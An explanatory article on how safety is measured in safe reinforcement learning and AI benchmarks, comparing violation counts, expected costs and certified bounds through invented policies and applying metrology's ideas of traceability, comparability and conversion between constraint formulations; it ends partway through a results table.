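# Comparing AI safety measures that define safety differently

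## What do violation counts, expected costs and certified bounds each report?

A safety measure for an AI system is a number that describes how often or how badly the system behaves unsafely, or how likely it is to do so. Researchers may count the times the system broke a rule, average a penalty over many runs, or derive an upper limit on the probability of failure. All of these results are called "safety", so whether a ranking of systems by safety is meaningful depends on what each number measures. The definitions are most explicit in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents to do a task while avoiding harm.

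In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that is high when the task is going well. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy in the usual way, as the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward, and the policy is also what is assessed for safety. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its horizon is the maximum number of steps it can have.

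It is hard to make an agent safe through reward alone. A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a robot hits something, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They therefore track unsafe behaviour with a separate number, the cost. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, simulates robots that cross a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. By default, the cost of a step is 1 if the robot does anything listed as unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

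The standard model that holds these pieces together is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward, one or more costs, and a threshold for each cost. Let cₜ be the cost at step t, let H be the horizon, and let S be the total cost of an episode:

S = Σ cₜ, summed over the steps t = 1, …, H.

With R for the total reward and d for the threshold, the usual problem is to

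maximise E[R] subject to E[S] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over all the ways an episode can go. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to Eitan Altman's work of 1999 and treat this constraint on the average as the default. A threshold above zero may look odd for a safety rule. Ray and colleagues reason that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. In their experiments every episode lasted 1,000 steps and d was 25.

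### A test log, an average and a proof

A violation count comes from a test log. Someone runs N episodes, an evaluator (the code, person or model that decides whether behaviour counts as unsafe) marks the unsafe steps, and the count is

V = Σ 1[Sᵢ > 0], summed over the test episodes i = 1, …, N,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. This formula counts episodes with at least one violation. Adding up the unsafe steps gives another count from the same log. Either way the result is a record of N particular episodes, and often not many: in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026), the default test is 100 held-out episodes. Dividing V by N gives an estimate of the violation probability P(S > 0), the chance that an episode contains at least one violation.

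Expected cost is the quantity in the constraint above,

J = E[S].

The expected cost J is a property of a policy in a given environment. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by averaging the total cost over a batch of runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes the expectation over the starting state and the random disturbances along the way. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines J differently, multiplying each cost by a discount factor below 1 raised to the power of the step number. With a factor of 0.99, an unsafe act at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of the same act at the start. Ray and colleagues use no discount in their constraint, and neither does the example below.

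A certified bound comes from a proof, and has the form

P(S > 0) ≤ ε, with confidence at least 1 − β.

The proof may start from a mathematical model of how the environment responds to actions, or from test runs and a statistical theorem. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes the second approach for neural network controllers. The verifier treats the controller as a black box, runs it, counts the failures and calculates which ε that count supports. For example, ninety runs without a failure are enough to support an ε of 0.05 at 99% confidence. Here ε limits the chance that a new episode goes wrong, while β limits the chance that the sampled runs were unrepresentative and the stated ε is false. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) explains that a certificate learned from a random sample has a random failure probability, so 99% confidence refers to the draw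 of the whole sample, not to the share of episodes that are safe.

Papers use the symbol δ differently. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026), δ is the confidence itself, so a value near 1 is good. The main safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, so a value near 0 is good in that theorem.

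The word "guarantee" also doesn't specify which quantity a proof limits. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs during training keeps its *expected cost* below the threshold. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a prior model of the environment with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe, with a margin, under everything the prior model allows. The result is strong, but it limits an average cost rather than the chance of any violation.

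### Policies A, B and C

Three invented policies show how these measures differ. As in Safety Gym, episodes have 1,000 steps and each unsafe step costs 1. Policy A is safe in 99% of episodes and unsafe for 100 steps in each of the others. Policy B is safe in half of its episodes and unsafe for one step in each of the others. Policy C has no behavioural record, only a certificate that its violation probability is at most 0.05, at 99% confidence.

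| Policy | What is known | Expected cost | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsafe in 1% of episodes, for 100 steps | 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 | 0.01 |
| B | Unsafe in 50% of episodes, for 1 step | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | Certificate only | Between 0 and 50, if the bound holds | At most 0.05, at 99% confidence |

B is twice as safe as A by expected cost, but A is fifty times as safe as B by violation probability. Both calculations are correct, and more data would not reconcile them. Knowing how the harm occurs could help decide between them. If damage builds up with time spent in a danger zone, as it does with wear or radiation, total cost is the better guide and B is preferable. If a single unsafe step can wreck the robot, A is preferable because it puts the robot at risk in one episode in a hundred, compared with one in two for B. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of this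 second kind, including a robot arm's torque limits, where exceeding the limit once can do irreversible damage.

The violation count does not break the tie, because "violations" can mean violating episodes or unsafe steps, and the two counts favour different policies. In a test of 1,000 episodes, A would produce about 10 violating episodes and 1,000 unsafe steps, while B would produce about 500 of each.

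C is harder to place. If it never does anything unsafe, its expected cost is 0. If it is unsafe in 5% of episodes and stays unsafe for all 1,000 steps of each, its expected cost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. The certificate is consistent with both extremes and with everything between them, so C may be better than A and B on every count or fifty times as costly as A. A's own violation probability of 0.01 lies inside C's bound, so C might even *be* policy A. B it cannot be, unless the certificate is one of the unlucky ones that the 99% leaves room for, and in that case the ceiling of 50 falls as well. Against Safety Gym's threshold of 25, A and B both pass easily, while for C the question has no answer without further information. (Narrowing the interval takes assumptions about how long violations last, which is where conversion rules come in.)

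### Choices behind the numbers

A, B and C are simple because the example fixes choices that a real paper has to make, including what counts as unsafe and how much cost to assign to it. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) uses a yes-or-no indicator as the cost, on the ground that hand-made alternatives rely too heavily on knowledge of the particular task. It also mentions work on driving in which cost depends on the car's distance from the edge of the road. An average of 0.5 on one scale has no fixed relation to 0.5 on the other. Papers that use indicators must also decide how to count a step in which a robot breaks two rules at once. Safety Gym can add the two costs or assign a cost of 1 to the step however many rules are broken. Ray and colleagues used the second option in their experiments.

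The definition of "violation" varies just as much. In the example, one unsafe step is enough for an episode to count as a violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) defines the violation rate as the share of training episodes whose total cost exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 25 and episodes like those in the example, A's rate would be 1%, and B's would be zero instead of 50%, because its episodes never cost more than 1. *CSPO* (2026) defines violation frequency as the share of training epochs (rounds of training) in which the *average* episode cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. If each epoch contained many episodes, A and B would both score zero, or very nearly. These definitions are suited to testing whether an algorithm stays within the threshold it was given, but they are poor evidence of how often anything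 unsafe happened.

Violation rates also depend on what the count is divided by. The 2022 evaluation of model-free methods divides the number of cost signals by the length of the episode, which gives A a rate of 0.001 per step and B a rate of 0.0005. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that handle household objects, instead reports violations per "triggered event". Its software registers a triggered event whenever a safety rule becomes relevant, for instance when the robot grasps an object and must hold it steadily until release. Huang, Huynh and colleagues chose this measure because raw counts depend on how often risky situations arise, so a robot that seldom manages to pick anything up will seldom drop anything. However, a policy that needlessly enters many risky situations and handles most of them well gets a good score per triggered event, and the raw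 count is arguably a better measure for that policy.

An agent that learns by trial and error may have its accidents while learning. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. A's expected cost of 1.0 describes only the finished policy, and there could have been any number of collisions during training. *Safety Gym* therefore reports both the average cost per episode and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of training steps. A run that stays exactly at its threshold of 25 per 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of 0.025. In *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, "cumulative violation" covers only the cost above the budget. With a budget of 25, a training run with a steady cost of 24 per episode would score zero on that measure and 0.024 on the cost rate. *Safety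 Gym* argues for including all costs because equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk. That seems the better argument when the question is how much harm training did.

An algorithm's ranking can depend on which measure is used. In the *CRAX* tests, an algorithm called P3O had the highest average learning efficiency of the constrained methods compared, but also the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks. A table covering only the final policies would not have shown the cumulative violation.

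Each of these numbers also applies only to a particular set of situations. Safety Gym draws a new layout of obstacles for each episode, and its harder levels contain more obstacles, which sharply raises the average cost of agents trained without constraints. The statistical bounds in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* hold only for starting states within a specified set. A count of zero violations can also mean that the relevant situation never came up. Huang and colleagues ran their rules in two simulators, and in one of them, LIBERO, the rule against carrying contamination from raw food to clean objects was never triggered, so any policy would have had zero violations of that rule there.

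### How many meanings "safe" has

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the broadest definition in common use. It covers learning that respects safety constraints, or merely ensures reasonable performance, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". A method that crashes a hundred robots in training but none in deployment therefore qualifies, as does one that never crashes any.

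Later surveys divide safety into categories that do not match. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts constraints by strength, from hard ones that the system always satisfies, through ones it satisfies with some probability, to soft ones that training only encourages. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions. Two are general definitions from reference works, one about protection from harm and the other about keeping risk acceptable. Under the other three, an agent is safe if it never reaches a state that humans have labelled unsafe, if it acts as humans desire, or if it can always return to any state it has visited, so that its errors are reversible. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded" and identify four aspects of it: consistent performance, respect for constraints,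 an objective that matches the true one, and acceptance of human intervention.

Even within the constraint-based approach, Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations. Four of them can serve to judge A and B:

- A limit of 25 on expected cost admits both policies.
- A limit of 0.05 on violation probability admits A and excludes B.
- A requirement that the total cost stay within 25 in *every* episode admits B and excludes A, because of A's rare episodes of 100 unsafe steps.
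- A requirement that no step ever be unsafe excludes both.

Expected cost is the most common safety measure in the field, partly because it is easy to optimise. It has the same mathematical structure as expected reward, so existing training methods carry over with little change. Violation probability does not have this structure, and Wachi and colleagues note that most work on it relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

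Some definitions of safety concern things that none of the three kinds of report measures. The figures for A and B do not show whether their errors are reversible, whether a human could have stopped them, or whether the list of unsafe acts was the right one. Ray and colleagues address the last question. Critics of constraints object that a badly designed cost function leaves an agent as unsafe as a badly designed reward function does, so separating the two only moves the problem. Ray and colleagues reply that cost functions, like reward functions, can be learned from human judgements, and that a rule such as not striking a person should transfer between tasks more easily than a description of the task itself. They offer this as a conjecture, and their experiments do not test it, since they use only hand-written costs.

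## What does metrology require before two results can be compared?

Policies A and B each have two correct safety figures, and the figures rank them in opposite orders. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a test for whether comparing two figures makes sense. The terms of the test come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains for eight international organisations.

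### From the measurand to the metre

A measurand is the quantity someone intends to measure. An older edition of the VIM defined it as the quantity subject to measurement, and the difference matters when a tester measures one thing to learn about another. For example, an analyst may estimate how much protein a food contains by measuring its nitrogen and converting. Protein is the measurand, so nitrogen from any other source makes the result wrong, even if the analyst measured the nitrogen accurately. A safety tester has the same problem when trying to learn how often a robot would injure people from a log that shows only how often it entered a marked zone. One solution is to state a narrower measurand. For policy A, that could be the probability that a 1,000-step episode in a named simulator, begun from a stated range of starting positions, contains at least one step that a named cost function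 marks as unsafe.

Calibration has two steps. Someone presents an instrument with standards of known value and records its readings, with the uncertainties of both, and then uses the relation between them to turn later readings into results. An evaluator can go through the same steps. Suppose a tester gives it episodes whose correct verdicts the tester already knows. It flags 90% of the episodes that contain a violation and, by mistake, 2% of those that do not. On policy A, whose true violation probability is 0.01, this evaluator would flag about 2.9% of episodes (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288). The tester can then work backwards:

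violation probability = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01.

Without the calibration, A would look almost three times as dangerous as it is. The uncertainties in the two error rates carry over into the corrected figure.

JCGM's *metrological traceability* defines a result as traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a stated reference, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty. For example, a grocer checks a scale against a set of weights, a laboratory checks those weights against better ones, and the laboratory's weights trace back to a national standard for the kilogram. The statement of the reference must include when it was used in the chain. If a result depends on several inputs, each input needs its own chain, and the effort spent on each chain should match how much its input contributes to the result.

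Under JCGM's definition of *metrological comparability of measurement results*, two results are comparable when they concern quantities of the same kind and are traceable to the same reference. JCGM's example is the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London. The first is roughly a thousand times longer and is measured with very different instruments, but both are lengths traceable to the metre. The values and their uncertainties do not need to be of similar size.

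JCGM warns that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is adequate for a given purpose or that there are no mistakes. A violation probability with an uncertainty of 0.05 could have a perfect traceability chain and still be useless for telling a policy that fails in 1% of episodes from one that fails in 3%. A chain can also be complete on paper even if a tester has loaded the wrong version of the cost function.

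### Agreement within uncertainty

Comparability does not mean that two results agree. For agreement metrologists use a different term, compatibility. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results*, from the international union of chemists, applies it to results for one specified measurand. Two results x₁ and x₂ are compatible if

|x₁ − x₂| < k · u(x₁ − x₂),

where u(x₁ − x₂) is the standard uncertainty of the difference and k is a multiple chosen beforehand, often 2. The uncertainty of the difference follows from the uncertainties of the two results and their covariance, which measures how far their errors move together:

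u(x₁ − x₂)² = u₁² + u₂² − 2 cov(x₁, x₂).

Suppose two laboratories each test policy A for 1,000 episodes. One finds 10 violating episodes and the other finds 16, which gives estimated violation probabilities of 0.010 and 0.016. The standard uncertainty of a share p in n independent episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.0031 and 0.0040 here. If the estimates have no covariance, the uncertainty of their difference is 0.0051. The gap of 0.006 is less than twice that, so the results are compatible. If the second laboratory had found 24 violating episodes, the gap of 0.014 would have exceeded twice the recalculated uncertainty, which is about 0.0115. IUPAC explains such a failure as either an incorrect measurement, for example one whose uncertainty was underestimated, or a change in the quantity between measurements. In a simulator, a software update could cause such a change.

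Covariance can change whether two results count as compatible. Suppose that both laboratories ran the same 1,000 obstacle layouts, and that the 10 layouts that went wrong in one test were all among the 16 that went wrong in the other. The uncertainty of the difference then drops to about 0.0024, and the gap of 0.006 is too large for the results to be compatible. The laboratories disagree on six layouts, and chance in selecting the layouts cannot explain this because both used the same ones.

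Results must be comparable before anyone can learn from their disagreement. The Earth–Moon and Paris–London distances are comparable but far from compatible, and nobody expects them to be compatible because they are different measurands. The same is true of the violation probabilities of A and B, which are 0.01 and 0.5.

Agreement between results does not show that they are traceable to a reference. Metrologists illustrate this with a story about a retired sea captain on an island who fires a cannon at noon every day. He takes the time from the watchmaker in town, then finds out that the watchmaker sets his clocks by the cannon. Their times always agree and would pass any test of compatibility, but both could be an hour wrong because neither man has checked the time against any other source.

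Safety tests can be circular in the same way. In many tests of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, another language model acts as the evaluator. If its developers validate it only against the verdicts of a third model, which other developers had tuned to agree with models like the first, high agreement is weak evidence that the verdicts are right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and alignment, makes the related point that layers of model-based evaluation can add uncertainty when nobody anchors them to human judgement or to the outcome of a real task.

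### When an agreed procedure is the reference

A natural objection is that none of this can apply to safety, because safety has no unit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) contrasts safety metrics with temperature, whose scale rests on physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Only 79 (38%) of the benchmarks it reviews explicitly base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard.

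The lack of a physical reference point is a real difference, but it does not by itself rule out comparison. The references that JCGM allows include measurement procedures as well as units, and many ordinary measurements rely on a procedure. ISO 17034, a standard for producers of reference materials, calls a quantity defined this way an "operationally defined measurand"; it is also commonly called a "method-defined measurand". The standard's examples are crude fibre in foods, impact toughness, enzyme activities and extractable lead in soils. Extractable lead is the lead that a prescribed treatment removes from the soil. A stronger acid would remove more, so the "true" extractable amount has no meaning until the treatment is specified.

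Metrologists do not accept every such procedure as a reference. CCQM (2019), the international committee for chemical and biological measurement, set four conditions for listing laboratories' services for a method-defined measurand in the international database of measurement capabilities. The measurand must fall within the committee's field. It must have an international agreement and a specific definition behind it. It must be a stable reference point in time, reproducible without dependence on one particular material. And the method must stand at the top of a calibration hierarchy, so that other laboratories can calibrate against it. The task group tried the conditions on familiar cases:

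| Quantity | Eligible? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| pH | Yes | All inputs trace to SI units except one, which a convention fixes |
| Catalytic activity of enzymes | Yes | Seven agreed reference methods prescribe the reaction conditions |
| Moisture in grain | No | National oven methods vary widely in procedure and result |
| Protein in blood, by an antibody test (ELISA) | No | Test kits give different results, and there is no agreed reference method |
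| Protein in food, by the Kjeldahl method | No | The factor that converts nitrogen to protein depends on the food |

The case of pH is the most encouraging for measuring safety. In theory, pH depends on the activity of hydrogen ions, but CCQM states that no thermodynamically valid method can measure the activity of a single ion. Chemists agreed on a particular electrical cell and a convention for the term they could not measure, and pH meters around the world are calibrated on that basis. Where a measurand fails, CCQM recommends a narrower definition. For the Kjeldahl method, it suggests defining the measurand as the amount of nitrogen in the food instead of the amount of protein. A safety test could similarly report "unsafe steps under this cost function" and leave the word "safety" out of the result.

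Stability over time could be easier to achieve in AI than in chemistry in one respect, because anyone can keep an exact copy of a simulator. It is harder to achieve when the evaluator is a commercial model that its owner can alter or withdraw. A laboratory can avoid this problem by using an evaluator with public weights and storing a copy of them.

Under the ISO definition, results that depend on an agreed procedure are comparable only if they come from the same procedure. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show how much results can differ when the procedure changes. They took five benchmarks that test whether language models give harmful answers, all with categories of harm drawn from the usage policies of major AI companies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is an evaluator together with its instructions and its threshold.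 Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran 13 open models on every prompt set and put every answer through all five scorers. They generated each answer once and reused it, so a difference between scorers could not come from the models. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer classified 97% of the answers as unsafe. The other four scorers classified about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers as unsafe.

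The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts an answer as unsafe if it answers the question to some degree. The JailbreakBench scorer, which produced the 12%, looks for specific harmful details. The two scorers have different method-defined measurands, so averaging 97% and 12% would be like averaging the amounts of lead that two different acids extract. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the measured unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. If it holds up, JCGM's rule about matching effort to influence implies that the scorer should be properly calibrated before other parts of such a test.

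An agreed procedure may still measure something that isn't worth knowing. Everyone could adopt the same poor test and get comparable results. Chemists value pH because it helps them predict how solutions behave. A safety procedure likewise needs evidence that lower scores are associated with less harm in use.

### The test applied to policies A, B and C

The results for A and B are two quantities of the same kind, expected cost and violation probability. Neither has a physical standard, so the common reference would have to be a procedure. It would specify the simulator and its version, the range of starting states, the 1,000-step horizon, the cost function, and the rule that an episode counts as a violation if it has at least one unsafe step. Comparing two real policies from two papers would require checking each item. If any item differed, the results would be for two different method-defined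 measurands with the same name.

Two results must also measure the same kind of quantity to be comparable. Policy B has an expected cost of 0.5 and a violation probability of 0.5. Neither figure has a physical unit, but they are not comparable because one is an average number of unsafe steps and the other is a chance. They are equal only because each of B's bad episodes contains exactly one unsafe step. Similarly, engineers state torque in newton metres, and a newton metre is also a joule, but nobody compares a torque with an amount of energy.

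C shares only violation probability with A and B. Whether it also shares their reference depends on how its certificate was produced. If the verifier ran C in the same simulator, from the same range of starting states and with the same cost function, the reference is the same. If the proof used a mathematical model of the robot, the traceability chain also needs a documented limit on how far the model and the simulator can differ. The prior model with a known error bound that Vignola and colleagues assume in their safety proof could provide that limit. Without it, C's figure of 0.05 is traceable to the model and A's figure of 0.01 to the simulator, so comparing them relies on an unverified assumption that the model matches the simulator closely enough.

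Even with a shared reference, the compatibility formula does not apply directly to C, because it needs a value and a standard uncertainty, and C has a ceiling and a confidence level. A and C, or B and C, may therefore be comparable in JCGM's sense, but comparing them still requires statistical work that metrology's basic vocabulary does not cover.

### Proposals for a metrology of AI

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) observes that scientists report a mass or a length with the precision and resolution of the instrument, while AI researchers routinely compare two systems on a dataset without asking whether it can detect a difference as small as the one between them. The paper uses a word-similarity benchmark as its example. The two laboratories that tested policy A were likewise limited by their measurements. With separate samples of 1,000 episodes, they could not tell a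 violation probability of 0.010 from one of 0.016.

In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for a separate profession of "model metrology". They compare the builders of language models, who also build most of the tests, with early scientists who ground their own lenses. They want tests that are tied to a concrete task, easy for users to run with their own requirements, and newly generated each time, since a model can memorise a fixed set of questions. Such tests would probably be better at predicting how a system performs in one company's product, but their results would be harder to compare. A test that every user adapts is not an agreed procedure, and changing questions do not provide a stable reference point in CCQM's sense. A compromise might be to keep the program that generates the questions unchanged and publish how much results vary between batches.

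Perrier (2025) makes a more theoretical proposal in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes AI evaluation as a "wild-west of largely incommensurable practices". Perrier would combine metrology with psychometrics, which infers hidden traits from test answers, and with the representational theory of measurement, which sets out when numbers faithfully reflect an order among things, such as "at least as capable as". These conditions matter for safety scores because a five-point harm rating may show that one answer is worse than another without showing that it is twice as bad. The paper is an extended abstract that outlines what a measurement theory for AI should contain but does not yet derive a scale for any safety property.

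*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists metrology for AI risk assessment as a research priority, on the grounds that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision, and that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that those sharing a metric name often use different judges, units of analysis and ways of aggregating results. "Safety score", for instance, can refer to never leaking forbidden information in one benchmark and to a weighted medical rating in another. The catalogue gives examples of such collisions but does not count them. Solanke recommends that each benchmark have a registry entry that defines its metrics exactly. *EvalSafetyGap* found no single protocol in the sources it reviewed that covers several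 dimensions of safety and that testers apply consistently to the leading models.

Metrology organisations have begun to work on the problem. According to *28th Meeting* (2026), the JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that the metrology and AI communities need terms they both recognise. *AI in a metrological context* (2026), the agenda of a March workshop at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), includes talks on certifying safety-relevant AI applications and on metrics for testing AI systems.

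ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft of a fourth edition that went to a vote between April and July, adds a chapter on nominal properties, which are categories without an order. It includes an entry on the comparability of results that assign things to categories. This could help with comparing safety measures, because an evaluator's verdict on a single episode, such as "collision" or "spill", is a result of that type. Even metrologists are slow to agree on vocabulary, however. JCGM's two working groups could not settle on a new definition of "measurement uncertainty" for this edition and kept the old one in the draft.

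The largest institutional commitment so far is the UK government's Centre for AI Measurement, announced in January 2026. It sits under the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which keeps the country's measurement standards. The contract is worth £10.5 million before tax over the four years from April 2026, according to the notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The centre is at an early stage. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, describes a call for evidence, open until 9 October, that would help determine which testing problems it takes on first. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists two short talks on measurement protocols for AI in the programme for the opening on 10 November. The centre's stated aims include defining what a test measures and quantifying the uncertainty, which are the parts of a safety result that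 papers most often leave implicit.

NPL concedes in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that such institutes lack the money and staff of large technology companies, and that metrology's thoroughness makes rapid development difficult. It expects other organisations to do the continuing checks on whether AI systems conform to standards. An institute like NPL could still develop the reference procedure and calibrate the evaluators that others use, much as it does for weights. Developers and testers would first have to agree on a procedure.

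## When can one safety measure be converted into another?

A shared test procedure makes two violation probabilities comparable, but if one paper reports only a violation probability and another only an expected cost, comparing them requires a rule for converting one measure into the other. Designers need such rules too, because a safety requirement and a training method often use different measures. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from NASA. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% and 96% respectively. The usual methods for constrained Markov decision processes cannot handle such a requirement directly, because they limit an expected sum of costs.

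### Seven ways to write a safety constraint

Most published conversion rules relate constraints to each other. Wachi and colleagues write seven common formulations in one notation. In the table, d is a threshold, dₜ is a threshold for step t, and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 if there is no discounting. "Almost surely" means with probability 1.

| Formulation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d |
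| Time in unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ 1[state at step t is unsafe]] ≤ d |
| Joint chance constraint | P(at least one state in the episode is unsafe) ≤ d |
| Expected cost per step | E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ at every step |
| Cumulative cost, almost surely | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ d) = 1 |
| Cost per step, almost surely, constant threshold | P(cₜ ≤ d) = 1 at every step |
| Cost per step, almost surely, changing threshold | P(cₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 at every step |

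The survey defines two relations between formulations. Formulation X is transformable into formulation Y if, for every constraint of type X, some constraint of type Y allows exactly the same policies. Y is a conservative approximation of X if, for every constraint of type X, some constraint of type Y allows only policies that the X constraint allows, though perhaps not all of them. For example, a limit on time in unsafe states is transformable into a limit on expected cumulative cost, because a designer can set the cost to 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

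Even a constraint so strict that no policy meets it counts as a conservative approximation, so the definition does not show how many good policies an approximation excludes. The inequality behind the survey's main example gives a better idea of this loss, and it also applies to reported numbers.

### The inequality and its converse

Suppose that every unsafe step costs 1, every other step costs 0, and there is no discounting. Let uₜ be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The total cost S is then the number of unsafe steps, and

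P(S > 0) = P(u₁ = 1 or u₂ = 1 or … or u_H = 1)

≤ P(u₁ = 1) + P(u₂ = 1) + … + P(u_H = 1)

= E[u₁] + E[u₂] + … + E[u_H]

= E[S].

The second line uses Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The third line holds because the expected value of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The last line holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The violation probability is therefore at most the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues take this argument from Ono and colleagues, who used it to replace a joint chance constraint with a constraint on an expected sum.

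The converse needs only the horizon H. An episode without a violation has S = 0, and an episode with one has at most H unsafe steps. In every episode, then, S ≤ H · 1[S > 0]. Averaging both sides gives E[S] ≤ H · P(S > 0), and the two results together give

E[S] / H ≤ P(S > 0) ≤ E[S].

For policies A, B and C, with their 1,000-step episodes, the conversions come out as follows.

| Policy | Expected cost | Range this implies for the violation probability | Violation probability | Range this implies for the expected cost |
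|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.001 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0005 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 500 |
| C | Unknown | None | At most 0.05 | 0 to 50 |

For B, the upper limit of 0.5 is exact. Each of its bad episodes contains one unsafe step, so the sum in Boole's inequality counts each bad episode once. For A, the sum counts each bad episode 100 times and reaches 1. That upper limit is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

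The conversion can also reverse the ranking. A reader who saw only the two expected costs and treated the upper limits as estimates would put the probability of a violation at 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and wrongly conclude that B is less likely to have one. Expected costs show which of two policies has the lower violation probability only if the two implied ranges do not overlap, which requires one cost to be more than H times the other. For 1,000-step episodes, that ratio must exceed 1,000, and few published comparisons would show such a gap.

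Safety Gym's usual threshold of 25 is no better, because a policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 can have a violation probability anywhere from 0.025 to 1. Such a policy could be unsafe in every episode and still pass.

Both limits also depend on the cost assigned to each unsafe step. If each of B's unsafe steps had a cost of 0.1, its expected cost would be 0.05 but its violation probability would still be 0.5, so the expected cost would no longer be an upper limit on the violation probability. Dividing the expected cost by the smallest cost of an unsafe step corrects this. Converting in the other direction requires multiplying the horizon by the largest cost of a step, which can exceed 1 if a benchmark adds up the costs of several broken rules.

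If a violation means that total cost S exceeds a budget d, Markov's inequality gives P(S > d) ≤ E[S] / d. With a budget of 25, the upper limits are 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B, while the true values are 0.01 and 0. A policy whose expected cost equals the budget gets an upper limit of 1. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) instead certifies the probability directly. This is harder because the probability depends on how total cost is distributed around the budget, and a small error in the model of the environment can shift probability from one side of the budget to the other.

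### How long violations last

The two measures differ by one factor, the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has at least one. Call it m. Then

E[S] = P(S > 0) · m.

This is an equality, with m = 100 for A and m = 1 for B. If a paper reports m along with either measure, readers can calculate the other.

Partial knowledge of m also helps. Suppose C's robot has a watchdog that ends the episode no later than the fifth unsafe step. The upper bound on C's expected cost then falls from 50 to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, so C beats both A and B on this measure, even though its certificate is unchanged.

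Ono and colleagues measured how loose Boole's inequality is in a path-planning task. A simulated vehicle had 50 steps to cross a map with obstacles while random disturbances pushed it off course. The researchers set a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, computed a policy, and estimated its actual probability of failure from 10,000 runs.

| Limit | Expected unsafe steps per run | Estimated probability of failure |
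|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0870 | 0.0805 |
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0081 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

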